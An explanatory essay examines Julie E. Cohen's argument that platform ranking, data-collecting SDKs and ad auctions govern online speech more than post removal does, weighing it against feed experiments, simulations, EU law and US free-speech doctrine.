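# Julie E. Cohen on the digital public sphere as infrastructure

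## What Cohen means by infrastructure, and the speech-law view she criticises

Julie E. Cohen is an American legal scholar who has taught at Georgetown University since 1999 and writes on copyright, privacy and technology. She argues that the systems that collect data about internet users, rank what they see and price advertising govern online communication more than decisions to remove posts do. *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere* (2023) says that debates about online speech concentrate on who owns a communication system and what the owner takes down, and so neglect how the whole system directs the flow of content. The essay is a work of legal theory that draws on research in law, communication studies and the sociology of technology. It does not discuss generative AI or propose regulating platforms as public utilities. Cohen takes up both subjects in *Public Utility for What?*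 (2026), which adapts part of the earlier essay and extends the argument to the datasets behind generative AI. She finds the public-utility model useful for that purpose but insufficient.

Cohen uses "platform" to mean an intermediary that links its users through data, algorithms and standard connection protocols. Content governance covers everything that determines which content is available and how widely it spreads, so it includes ranking and pricing as well as removal.

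### The public sphere and American speech law

The "public sphere" of Cohen's title is the ideal of a shared, open and neutral domain in which people exchange and contest ideas. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this ideal its classic form in 1962. Under it, everyone may enter and speak, and ideas succeed or fail on their merits, whatever the ruler prefers. Some American legal scholars imagine ideas being tested through reasoned deliberation, and others imagine them competing in a kind of market. Cohen observes that experience has never matched either version, since most people have had less access to public debate than a privileged few, and have been listened to less when they took part. The ideal still matters to her because lawyers measure reality against it, and it influences what they notice.

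From the 1990s, many of these scholars hoped the internet would bring the ideal closer. Cohen thinks the industry's vocabulary encouraged them. She cites the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who pointed out that the word "platform" suggests a flat surface on which anyone can stand and speak, and draws attention away from the company that polices its edges. Christian Sandvig, another communication scholar, similarly found that people described search algorithms as obedient, politically neutral machinery, leaving out the users' data and the advertising business that shaped the results.

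The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so a platform that deletes a lawful post does not violate it. Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from liability both for content their users supply and for removing that content. The strength of this protection has become less certain. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 provides a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, a defender of the statute, objects in Techdirt's *section 230* archive that its real value lay in ending baseless cases as early as possible.

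In Section 230 cases, platforms' lawyers sometimes say that a platform arranging content is expressing an editorial opinion about what users would find useful. At other times they say that it offers neutral tools, or that it simply gives people what their past behaviour shows they want. Cohen finds these positions hard to reconcile. She thinks the platform performs a distinct function between users and content, and that calling it a publisher or a conduit diverts attention from that function.

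### The ownership-and-control view

Most American scholarship on free speech online focuses on who owns a communication system and what that owner removes. This ownership-and-control view has a respectable history in the twentieth century, when legal scholars traced how ownership, advertising money and broadcast licences affected who could reach the public as newspaper, then broadcasting and cable, empires grew. Digital networks gave owners finer control, letting them delete a single sentence or shut out a single speaker, so scholars who fear censorship have good reason to watch them.

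The other worry is that government officials who cannot lawfully ban a post may pressure a company to take it down, a practice lawyers call jawboning. The legal scholar Jack Balkin calls the wider pattern, in which states control speech through the companies that carry it, "new school speech regulation." If government pressure can turn a company's moderators into censors, it makes sense to keep officials away from moderation and to define any exception narrowly.

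Supporters of the speech-law view usually offer competition as the answer to powerful owners. With many owners there should be many editorial policies, and a speaker whom one company turns away can go to another. Where a few firms dominate, supporters turn to antitrust remedies, including breakups. American courts do not readily order breakups. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a federal judge rejected a breakup of Google's advertising-technology business that month.

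Scholars who share these premises still disagree about policy. Some oppose any official duty to moderate, arguing that regulation favours established firms and that nobody can identify illegal content perfectly. Others would require platforms to treat viewpoints equally, or to explain removals and hear appeals. Cohen complains that scholars on all sides recognise harm from removing posts much more readily than harm from leaving them up, even as evidence has accumulated of damage to public health, elections, marginalised communities and teenagers' mental health.

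She traces the difficulty partly to the fact that moderators work inside large firms with other priorities. Like any big bureaucracy, a moderation department makes mistakes and applies its rules inconsistently, and the rate and direction of its errors matter. But other departments also affect what people see, and they may have different goals. One team may remove abusive videos while another tries to lengthen viewing time. For Cohen, a platform's content governance is the sum of all these processes. Outsiders can rarely examine the whole, because platforms publish little beyond selected totals of removals.

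The language of censorship also obscures how platforms adjust visibility by degrees, because it suggests that a post is either up or down. Platforms can move a post higher or lower in a feed, attach a warning, hide it from other users without telling its author, or stop it from earning advertising money. They can do the same to an entire account, and they can act after publication or use filters that limit a post's reach from the start. Cohen adds that they could go further and end syndication deals with publishers that repeatedly break the rules, or reconsider the tools with which users form groups, though they seldom do. A debate confined to removal largely leaves out posts that remain online but reach almost nobody, and posts that the system pushes to millions.

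Among the defenders of the older view who have considered these arguments, Cohen singles out Daphne Keller, a scholar of platform law. Keller takes the proposals to regulate the platform business model seriously but fears that they would gradually lead to censorship. This is a serious objection, and pointing out that ranking matters does not answer it, because Keller could agree that feeds influence public debate and still doubt that a government can regulate them without favouring some messages over others.

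### Two accounts of infrastructure

Cohen begins her alternative with the term "infrastructure", which legal writing on online speech uses rarely and mostly in passing. When free-speech scholars do consider infrastructure, she says, they usually turn to Brett Frischmann, a law professor who studies it through economics.

Frischmann (2005), in *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, sets three conditions for infrastructure. People must be able to use the resource without using it up for others. Demand for it must come mainly from productive activity that needs it as an input. And it must serve as an input to a wide range of goods and services, including public goods and things that markets do not trade. His 2012 book, the one Cohen cites, repeats the conditions with small changes. One is that the first condition, non-rival use, need hold only over some appreciable range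 of demand. On a highway, for example, one more car does not slow other drivers at night, but it does at rush hour.

Frischmann locates most of a road's value in the commerce, work, communication and recreation that it makes possible, rather than in the pleasure of driving on it. Suppose that a volunteer would pay $5 to use an empty road and that the people she visits would gain $20 from her help. A $10 toll would keep her at home, and society would lose $25 of benefit even though letting her through would have cost nothing. Users pay only for what they themselves expect to gain, so their willingness to pay understates what their access is worth to society. Frischmann therefore sees a strong economic case for keeping much infrastructure open to all on equal terms.

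Cohen does not dispute the economics, but she criticises it for directing attention to who gets access and at what price more than to how an infrastructure configures what people do with it. For the second point she relies on *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), by Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder. They ask *when* something is an infrastructure instead of *what* one is, and answer that it becomes one in relation to organised practices. For example, a cook treats the water supply as a working part of making dinner, a plumber treats the same pipes as something to repair, and a city planner treats them as a variable in a complicated calculation.

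Star and Ruhleder list eight features that mark an infrastructure when it emerges:

- it sits inside other structures and technologies;
- it supports tasks without anyone having to assemble it afresh each time;
- it reaches beyond a single event or site;
- newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a community;
- it shapes a community's conventions and takes shape from them;
- it embodies standards that let it plug into other systems;
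- it grows on an installed base, with that base's strengths and limits;
- it becomes visible when it breaks down.

The list came out of fieldwork on the Worm Community System, software for some 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny nematode. Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 of them at 25 laboratories over three years. Most said they liked the system and found it easy to use, yet most had not signed on, and many turned to general internet tools such as Gopher and the early web browser Mosaic. The system was useful, but it never became infrastructure because most of the biologists did not make it part of their ordinary work. One case cannot establish a general theory, but this one shows why an accurate description of the software would not have settled whether it was infrastructure.

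Cohen takes from this work the idea that infrastructure becomes transparent to use, meaning so habitual that people stop noticing it. As she points out, lawyers use "transparency" for almost the opposite, the disclosure of how something works. A feed can be familiar to its users while its ranking rules remain secret. Her shorthand, that an arrangement becomes infrastructure when it sinks into the background, omits something Star and Ruhleder stress, which is that the same system can be background for one person and the object of another's work. An advertising buyer, for example, studies a system that casual users forget, so anyone who calls a platform invisible needs to specify to whom.

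Cohen's example of toll roads shows how her account differs from Frischmann's. She compares a toll system that makes every car stop with one that charges drivers' accounts while they travel at normal speed. Even if the owner, the price and the right to use the road were the same, traffic would move differently under the two systems. Over time, she adds, such differences lead to more lasting changes that favour speed and uninterrupted travel. Frischmann's framework can capture some of this effect, since an economist could count the delay at the booth along with the toll. It less easily captures the gradual change in what drivers expect and in what planners build around those expectations. Cohen makes the related point that a highway can connect a community or bypass it, whatever the toll.

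The contrast with Frischmann is also narrower than her essay suggests. He describes an electricity grid that serves a toaster and a computer alike, and whose owners do not determine what users do. But in *On the Infrastructural Nature of NPUs*, a commentary on a casebook about networks, platforms and utilities, he warns against "intelligent optimization by infrastructure owners". A broadband company that knows who is doing what online can use that knowledge to set prices and priorities. Frischmann defends network neutrality, the rule against such discrimination by broadband companies, as a limit on this power, but calls it insufficient because powerful firms also operate at the level of applications and content. He and Cohen share much of this worry, but he wants infrastructure to leave users' choices as open as possible, while she holds that every infrastructure steers its users somehow,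 so a society has to decide which kind of steering it will accept.

Cohen defines infrastructure as a structured arrangement that enables and shapes human activity across space and scale. It may begin as a public works project or grow out of many decisions by companies whose services become common. She uses the verb "infrastructuring" for the continuing work of building and maintaining it.

### Interface design, ownership and configuration

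Reformers often try to change platforms through design, which Cohen regards as related to her project but different from it. Design proposals mostly deal with what users can perceive: the wording of a consent request, the size of a button, or the "dark patterns" that make one option hard to find. Infrastructure thinking deals with the data collection and sorting that users don't see. A regulator could require "accept" and "refuse" buttons of equal size without changing the system that collects data from everyone who accepts. The boundary is not strict, since some privacy scholars use "design" for proposals to interrupt the data flows themselves, and Cohen cites their work with approval.

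She draws a similar distinction between owning a system and configuring it. Suppose a media company sells a video platform to a charitable trust. The trust publishes fairer removal rules and promises to resist pressure from officials, but it keeps the ranking system, which promotes whatever holds people's attention, and the data collection that supplies it. On the ownership-and-control view, much has improved, but Cohen's approach suggests that viewers would keep seeing much the same mix of videos, because the system that selects them has not changed. Competition would not necessarily help either, because ten owners who ranked videos the same way and relied on the same kind of advertising might offer similar feeds.

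Ownership still matters in this example, because the trust can order a new ranking system and the former owner no longer can. A breakup can also cut flows of data that one company had combined. The example gives reason to doubt only the assumption that a better owner, or more owners, will be enough to change what circulates. Cohen sees that assumption in Web3, a movement to replace large platforms with decentralised networks that use blockchain records. Its supporters talk of disruption, but she considers their faith in new ownership and control traditional free-speech thinking.

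The sale of TikTok is a partial real-world parallel. Masnick notes in a July 2026 Techdirt post that after new investors took a controlling stake, the Chinese company ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent and users carried on with the same app. An unchanged app is weak evidence about the system behind it, because a new owner can retrain the ranking system or redirect data without changing what users see. Judging on Cohen's terms whether the sale mattered for public debate would require comparing the ranking and data collection before and after it.

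## How ranking, data collection and advertising shape what spreads

Cohen names three parts of a platform to examine: the algorithms that rank content, the software development kits (SDKs) that platforms supply to app developers, and the dashboards through which advertisers buy placements. Users, developers and advertisers each deal with a different one, but she argues that the links between the three parts give online communication its distinctive patterns.

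### What each part does

A ranking algorithm uses data such as what a post contains, what a user has clicked, shared or watched, and whom that user knows. It estimates how likely the user is to respond to each item and puts the items, including advertisements, in order. The order only partly reflects what the user asked for, because the platform also wants people to stay and produce more data that it can turn into revenue. Meta's public description of the process, *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026), explains that several machine-learning models work together and that their input signals change frequently. Facebook also adds posts from pages and groups that the user may not follow, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026). Users don't see the scores or the posts that ranked too low to reach them.

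A software development kit (SDK) is ready-made code that spares developers from writing common functions. A developer might install one so that people can log in with an existing account or see a map. The SDK can also record what people do in the app, often including where they are, and send this data to the platform, which adds it to their profiles. The platform then sends content chosen to fit each profile back to the app. Cohen points out that neither the developer nor the user needs to know much about this exchange of data for the app to work. EU law gives users a right to make choices about the processing of their personal data, while American phone users get narrower settings, such as whether an app may track their location only while it is open. In both places, she says, companies design the choices to interfere with data collection as little as possible.

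Through an advertising dashboard, an advertiser supplies a description of an audience or a list of existing customers, and the platform searches for the users most likely to respond. On Meta's dashboard, an advertiser can upload several versions of an advertisement, some with only tiny differences, and Meta tests which version works best on which people. Advertisers buy "impressions", units that represent the likelihood that a user will view the advertisement, before anyone has viewed it. They cannot see how the platform sets its prices or verify that a person, rather than an automated program, viewed the advertisement.

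### The feedback loop and the auction

Suppose a running app contains a platform's software development kit (SDK), which reports that a woman runs every morning. The platform uses this to rank her feed and to show her an advertisement for shoes. She shares the advertisement with her running club. The platform now has more information about her and about whose attention she gets, and it can use both the next time it ranks posts or looks for an audience. The shoe company has contributed its customer list, the results of its tests and the money that funds the system.

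The way platforms allocate advertising space belongs to this loop because the highest bid does not always win. Meta's *Bidding overview*, part of its documentation for developers, explains that the company combines an advertiser's bid with the probability of the result the advertiser wants, and so calculates an "effective bid". Marketing firms describe a further term for quality. Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction* gives the rough formula:

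total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

In the following example, with invented numbers, a furniture shop and a campaign group compete to show an advertisement to the same person.

| | Furniture shop | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Estimated chance of a click | 1% | 4% |
| Bid × chance | $0.04 | $0.08 |
| Ad quality, in the same units | $0.01 | $0.01 |
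| Total value | $0.05 | $0.09 |

The campaign group wins with half the shop's bid. To beat it, the shop would have to bid more than $8 per click or make an advertisement that more people would click.

Cohen concludes from such arrangements that advertisers can win a good placement by supplying customer data or a message built to spread, as well as by paying money. The formula supports a narrower conclusion, that the auction favours provocative messages when provocation produces the response the advertiser is buying. The advertiser chooses which "action" counts, so a shop that wants purchases competes on the likelihood of a purchase, and outrage may not help it. Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook* notes that quality scores can also penalise an advertisement that many people hide.

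### Cohen's causal argument

From this loop Cohen builds an argument about democracy, which rests on four claims:

1. The loop favours content that people respond to and pass on.
2. Propagandists can exploit this without knowing how the ranking works.
3. Targeting and sharing reinforce each other.
4. The result damages shared facts and trust in democracy.

Outsiders don't need secret access to a platform to spread propaganda, because they can try out messages and keep the ones that do well. *The platform economy's infrastructural transformation of the public sphere* (2023) re-examines Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for its use of Facebook data, and concludes that its methods were quite standard. That fits Cohen's view that ordinary commercial tools are enough for propaganda, although a standard method can still be ineffective.

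Cohen argues that targeting takes a message to people already inclined to accept it. Their sharing helps it spread and gives the platform data on how they are connected, which makes later targeting more precise. She adds that targeting by political affinity loosens the traditional limits on what a campaign can acceptably say.

Cohen explains the damage using the idea of a "common knowledge attack" on democracy, which the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier described in 2018. Common knowledge is what people know and also know that others know. Citizens of a democracy disagree about who should govern, but they need a shared understanding of how that is decided. After an election, for example, the losing side is more likely to step aside if most people believe that officials counted the votes honestly and expect their neighbours to believe it too. Enough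 conflicting stories about the count can leave people unsure what everyone else accepts, even if the attacker converts no one to a doctrine. Cohen sees platforms as entry points and incubators for such attacks.

Some critics doubt that targeted advertising persuades people very well. Cohen replies that they misunderstand what its buyers want. Commercial advertisers get a familiar way to reach scattered audiences across many sites and devices, so whether the advertisements work in the traditional sense is "very nearly beside the point". Propagandists get the combination of targeting and sharing. Her reply explains why companies keep buying advertising of uncertain effect, but it is less complete for propaganda, because a message that circulates widely without changing what anyone believes, expects or does would not harm democracy.

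Cohen argues that would-be despots now have automated machinery for stirring up suspicion and resentment, and that it is tipping societies out of an imperfect democratic equilibrium and into one with more conspiracy thinking, xenophobia and authoritarianism. Others say that people were tribal and credulous long before social media. Cohen acknowledges that would-be despots have always existed too, but she compares this objection to denying that humans change the climate because there have always been storms.

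The climate analogy works logically, since something can worsen a problem it did not create, but it is not evidence that platforms have done so. Climate scientists have physical laws, long temperature records and models that estimate what would have happened without human emissions. Researchers who study public debate have no comparable laws and no agreed measure of its health, and nobody has located a society's tipping point. People also change their behaviour when they learn how a feed works, and companies rewrite their ranking systems, so the system under study keeps changing in ways the atmosphere does not.

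### Experiments on real feeds

Most experiments on these questions measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. Researchers often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran separate experiments on the feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, reduced reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings as robust null effects on polarisation and other political attitudes. These results count against the claim that engagement ranking damages democratic attitudes, and the advertising experiment gives some support to doubts that political advertising persuades.

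Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why switching off a ranking algorithm might do so little. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift relative to how widely people's answers vary. It also made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected polarisation.

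The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the same accounts. An experiment that only removes the algorithm could therefore miss its earlier effects. However, the effect of switching the algorithm on was measured in about 1,200 people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

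The same study offers direct evidence that ranking favours content people respond to. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also showed posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. The conservative tilt is harder to interpret. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. That finding fits Cohen's emphasis on how platforms are configured rather than who owns them, but Gauthier and colleagues also warn that the effects depend on the owner's preferences.

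A different experiment changed how much hostile content people saw and left the rest of the ranking alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days of normal use, it spent a week moving such posts down some participants' feeds and adding more of them to others'. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed feelings towards the other party by 2.11 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by 2.48. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals came close to including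 zero.

This is the clearest evidence that what a feed contains can affect hostility. It fits less well with the idea that ranking for engagement favours the most hostile political posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The wider literature tends to show otherwise. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that animosity towards the other side consistently drives higher engagement across platforms.

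In a larger and longer test, Stray and colleagues altered people's desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants received either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts or one that added news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 points. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. News knowledge and support for partisan violence did not change, so the experiment offers little support for the part of Cohen's argument about shared facts.

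The changes also reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32, and people reported slightly worse experiences overall. A company that ranks for engagement may not have found the feed that keeps people on the platform longest, which weakens the assumption that a less divisive feed must reduce the time users spend there.

All of these experiments changed only the participants' feeds and left everyone else's the same. Politicians and publishers had no reason to post differently, and participants' friends kept sharing what they saw in their own feeds. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure these wider effects, though they expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation further. Cohen's claim is about whole societies over many years, so these experiments cannot settle it, whether they found no effect or a shift of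 two points.

### Simulated platforms

Researchers can change an entire network at once in a simulation, but its users are software, not people. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 simulated users with profiles drawn from an American election survey and had a language model choose what each one posted and reposted and whom it followed. Over 10,000 steps, the users sorted themselves into partisan groups, and about a tenth of them gathered 75 to 80 per cent of all followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

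Half of each simulated feed consisted of highly reposted posts from accounts the user did not follow. This is a simple form of engagement ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg present the results as dysfunction without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. Their chronological version is the better test because it removes that feature. Attention was much less concentrated in that version, and the Gini coefficient for followers, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one account has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But the partisan groups remained, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. If real networks behave this way, engagement ranking explains much of the concentration of attention but little of the partisan sorting.

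Other modeling studies reach different conclusions about how much the algorithm is to blame. Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, found that like-minded communities can form even when nobody seeks out similar people, and that filtering can help mixed communities survive. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) uses a simulation validated against experiments with people, and its results support Cohen's emphasis on engagement. In *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), recommendations based on users' opinions produced like-minded clusters, but the ability to repost also strongly affected echo chambers.

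Simulated users have passed some tests of realism. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) exposed 13,835 simulated users to real posts from X and found that adding news changed their behaviour in the same direction as in a comparable study of people. The test covered only engagement with news over 20 time steps, so it doesn't show whether simulations can reproduce the slow formation of a network or the loss of a shared belief about elections.

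Even if Larooij and Törnberg are right about partisan sorting, their result does not clear platforms of responsibility. Platforms designed the repost button and decided that reposts would introduce users to new accounts, so both are infrastructure in Cohen's sense. But Cohen concentrates on data collection and advertising prices, and a regulator who changed only those would leave the repost button as it is.

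## Regulating data flows and advertising prices instead of posts

Cohen's 2023 proposals follow from her account of how ranking, software development kits (SDKs) and advertising dashboards reinforce one another. A regulator could change what advertisers gain from provocative messages, or reduce the data that platforms receive, without judging any post. She offers these ideas as starting points for experiments and describes most of them in a clause or two.

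### Fixing advertising prices

American legislators have mostly dealt with advertising dashboards by proposing disclosure, especially for election advertisements. Cohen expects this to achieve little, because many people seek out the disinformation that disclosure would expose, and propaganda often avoids any direct mention of an election. Privacy bills also tend to exempt contextual advertising, which targets a type of content instead of a type of person, so an advertiser could still place its message beside conspiracy videos.

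Cohen would rather change how platforms sell advertising. Prices in automated auctions change from second to second and depend partly on how precisely the parties can describe the viewer. Cohen suggests that regulators hold prices steady for 30 minutes or an hour, the blocks that television broadcasters have used for decades. They could also set price categories for different types of advertiser, much as music licensing has separate rates for concert arenas, bars and small shops. Both rules are meant to cut the link between an advertisement's price and how readily it spreads. A further rule, enforced through audits, would require platforms to exclude views by automated accounts from the totals they sell, so that advertisers pay only for views by people.

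Whether fixed prices would have this effect depends on whether advertisers pay per click or per view. In the earlier auction example, the furniture shop's advertisement had a 1 per cent chance of a click and the campaign group's had a 4 per cent chance. If a regulator fixed the price at $2 per click, the platform would expect to earn 2 cents from each showing of the shop's advertisement and 8 cents from each showing of the campaign's, so it would still prefer the campaign's. At a fixed price of 2 cents per view, it would earn the same from either. Even then, it might favour the campaign's advertisement for keeping people on the site, and it could still choose the audience by predicted response. A rule on prices alone would therefore leave part of the link in place.

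Cohen does not specify who would set the rates, which agency would enforce them or what they would cost. A small shop that now buys cheap advertising because it knows its customers well might pay more.

### Keeping data on the device

Cohen proposes that SDKs allow location data to enter an app but not leave it. Data about what people do in apps would stay in encrypted storage on the device, which engineers call sandboxing. Companies would have to certify that they comply, and auditors would check their compliance.

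In the earlier example of the woman who runs every morning, these rules would stop the running app from sending the platform data about her habit. The platform would then have less information for ranking her feed and choosing her advertisements. Cohen also expects the rules to protect against fraud, because predictive targeting helps scammers and payday lenders find people when they are most vulnerable. Real-time auctions increase users' exposure by broadcasting their data to many intermediaries and bidders.

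The platform would still know what the woman watches and shares in its own app, unless lawmakers extended the rule to that data. Cohen leaves open whether they should. A rule limited to SDKs could favour the largest platforms, which collect a great deal of data through their own services, over smaller advertising firms that depend on other companies' apps. Lawmakers would also need to allow exceptions, since a taxi app, for instance, has to send a passenger's location to a driver.

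### The European laws

Cohen compares her ideas with two European laws that were new when she wrote. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain their recommender systems, give users some choice over them and handle complaints fairly. Platforms must also prioritise reports of illegal content from approved organisations called "trusted flaggers". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, civic discourse, health and fundamental rights.

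Cohen thinks these are good ideas but expects them to have only limited success. Communities that want disinformation will not use new choices to avoid it, and research on warning labels has found unintended effects. The Act describes the risks in general terms and doesn't specify what companies must do to reduce them. She fears that companies will respond as they often do to the language of risk management, by making a minimal show of compliance.

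The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has since applied the risk duties to the design of feeds. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features breached the Act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok's parent company could be fined up to 6 per cent of its global turnover, and that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission made a further preliminary finding on 6 November. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can do harm when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission faults both TikTok's assessment of this risk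 and its attempts to reduce it.

Cohen underestimated how far a regulator might take vague duties, since the Commission is using them to challenge ranking itself. But the Commission's findings are not final, and they concern harm to mental health, which is easier to connect to a particular feed than damage to elections or public debate. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, still wants binding design rules instead of quick fixes, which is close to Cohen's complaint.

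Cohen prefers the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022), which applies to "gatekeepers", the dominant providers of services such as search, social networks and online advertising. She writes that the DMA would bar Google from combining data from Search and YouTube, or either with data from its advertising business. Her summary omits an important exception in Article 5(2) (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), which allows a gatekeeper to combine or cross-use personal data if it offers the user a specific choice and the user consents.

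The exception narrows Cohen's contrast between the two Acts. She criticises the DSA for relying on users' choices, but the DMA's limit on combining data relies on them too. In April 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under Article 5(2), charging Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between accepting the combination of their data for personalised advertising and paying a subscription. The Commission objected that Meta had not offered an equivalent service that used less personal data. It was enforcing the conditions for consent, so Meta could still combine the data of users who validly agreed.

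Cohen predicts that gatekeepers could also avoid the limit through SDKs. Google, for example, might design a kit that sent the same information separately to several of its services, so that none needed to get it from another. She thinks the Act leaves this gap because European lawmakers treat data collection as a matter for data-protection law. She does not discuss another part of Article 5(2), which restricts gatekeepers from processing the personal data of people who use third-party services that rely on the gatekeeper's own, if the purpose is advertising. This restriction appears to cover many advertising SDKs. However, consent lifts it too, and it does not cover data that a platform uses only to rank posts.

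The DMA does less about advertising prices. Gatekeepers must give advertisers and publishers daily price information on request, but they may keep using the pricing methods that Cohen wants to change.

### Web3

Web3's supporters hope communities will leave the large platforms for networks they own and govern. Cohen doubts that enough people will move. If they do, she expects new central services to appear, because people tend to gather where others already are.

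Cohen's main objection to decentralised ownership is that it would leave targeting intact. People would still use phones whose operating systems can track them, and advertisers would adapt to the new networks. Disinformation would still appeal to the communities that circulate it, even if they owned their networks. Blockchain records, which nobody can alter, would also make harassment campaigns permanent. This criticism is strongest against Web3 projects that change only who controls a network. A decentralised service that collected little data and carried no targeted advertising would avoid much of it.

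### Keller, Balkin and the risk of censorship

Cohen acknowledges the fear of gradual censorship raised by Daphne Keller, who was a lawyer at Google until 2015. Keller's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines the popular idea that government could leave harmful posts online but limit how far platforms spread them. She argues that a private company may allow speech and refuse to promote it, but that the government, with narrow exceptions, may not restrict speech or its reach.

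Keller relies on *United States v. Playboy*, in which the Supreme Court struck down rules that made cable operators limit access to a pornographic channel. The Court held that a law burdening speech because of its content must pass the same test as a law banning it. A duty to demote certain posts would therefore face the same scrutiny as a duty to delete them. Playboy won the case as a programmer even though the rules applied to cable operators, so internet users could also challenge a rule that formally applies only to platforms.

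Keller's practical concern is that a company facing liability will suppress lawful posts to be safe. The Supreme Court recognised this danger in *Smith v. California*, a case about a bookseller's liability for obscene books. Keller adds that people exploit such caution, as Ecuador's government did when it used bogus copyright notices to get American platforms to remove critical news reports and videos of police brutality. She reasons that demoting illegal posts will catch lawful speech too unless platforms can reliably tell them apart, in which case the law might as well require them to delete the illegal posts.

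These objections hardly apply to Cohen's proposals, which wouldn't require platforms to identify bad posts. Keller also excludes advertisements from her analysis. She thinks rules based on privacy and competition are the most promising and raise the fewest First Amendment problems, and that numerical limits on how far any post can spread might be lawful. On data collection, she is closer to Cohen than Cohen's footnote about her suggests.

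Jack Balkin also looks for solutions mainly outside speech doctrine. Balkin (2023) argues that changing First Amendment rules will do little to repair the professions and institutions that produce and spread knowledge, and that rebuilding them will take many years. For social media, he favours using competition, consumer-protection and privacy law to change business models. He would largely keep existing protection for false or harmful speech and reconsider only doctrines that might stop Congress from regulating digital businesses, such as those in recent decisions on commercial speech and data privacy.

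Cohen responds to fears of censorship by arguing that structural rules can be compatible with free-speech values. She wants lawyers to stop equating public control over a system's structure with censorship, and private control with resistance to power. She also cites work suggesting that limits on the business model are more likely to survive in court than rules about content. She goes further than Balkin in suggesting that free-speech law might permit, "or even" require, government to restore healthier conditions for public debate. The pricing and data rules do not depend on such a duty, which would raise Keller's worry again because courts would have to decide what healthy debate looks like.

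### What courts have decided about feeds

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate users' posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not examined all the situations each law covered. But the majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards. Meta (2025) quotes this language in its complaint against California, arguing that its feeds are "edited compilation[s]" that the Constitution protects. The majority did not decide whether the Constitution protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any independent content standards.

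California's SB 976 has become an important test of that open question. The law prohibits platforms from knowingly giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines such a feed by its use of information about the user or the user's device to select or rank posts, regardless of what the posts are about.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, first challenged the law as a whole. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block the rule on feeds. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported California in the case, explains that NetChoice had not gathered the evidence that *Moody* requires for such a broad challenge. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued over their own feeds.

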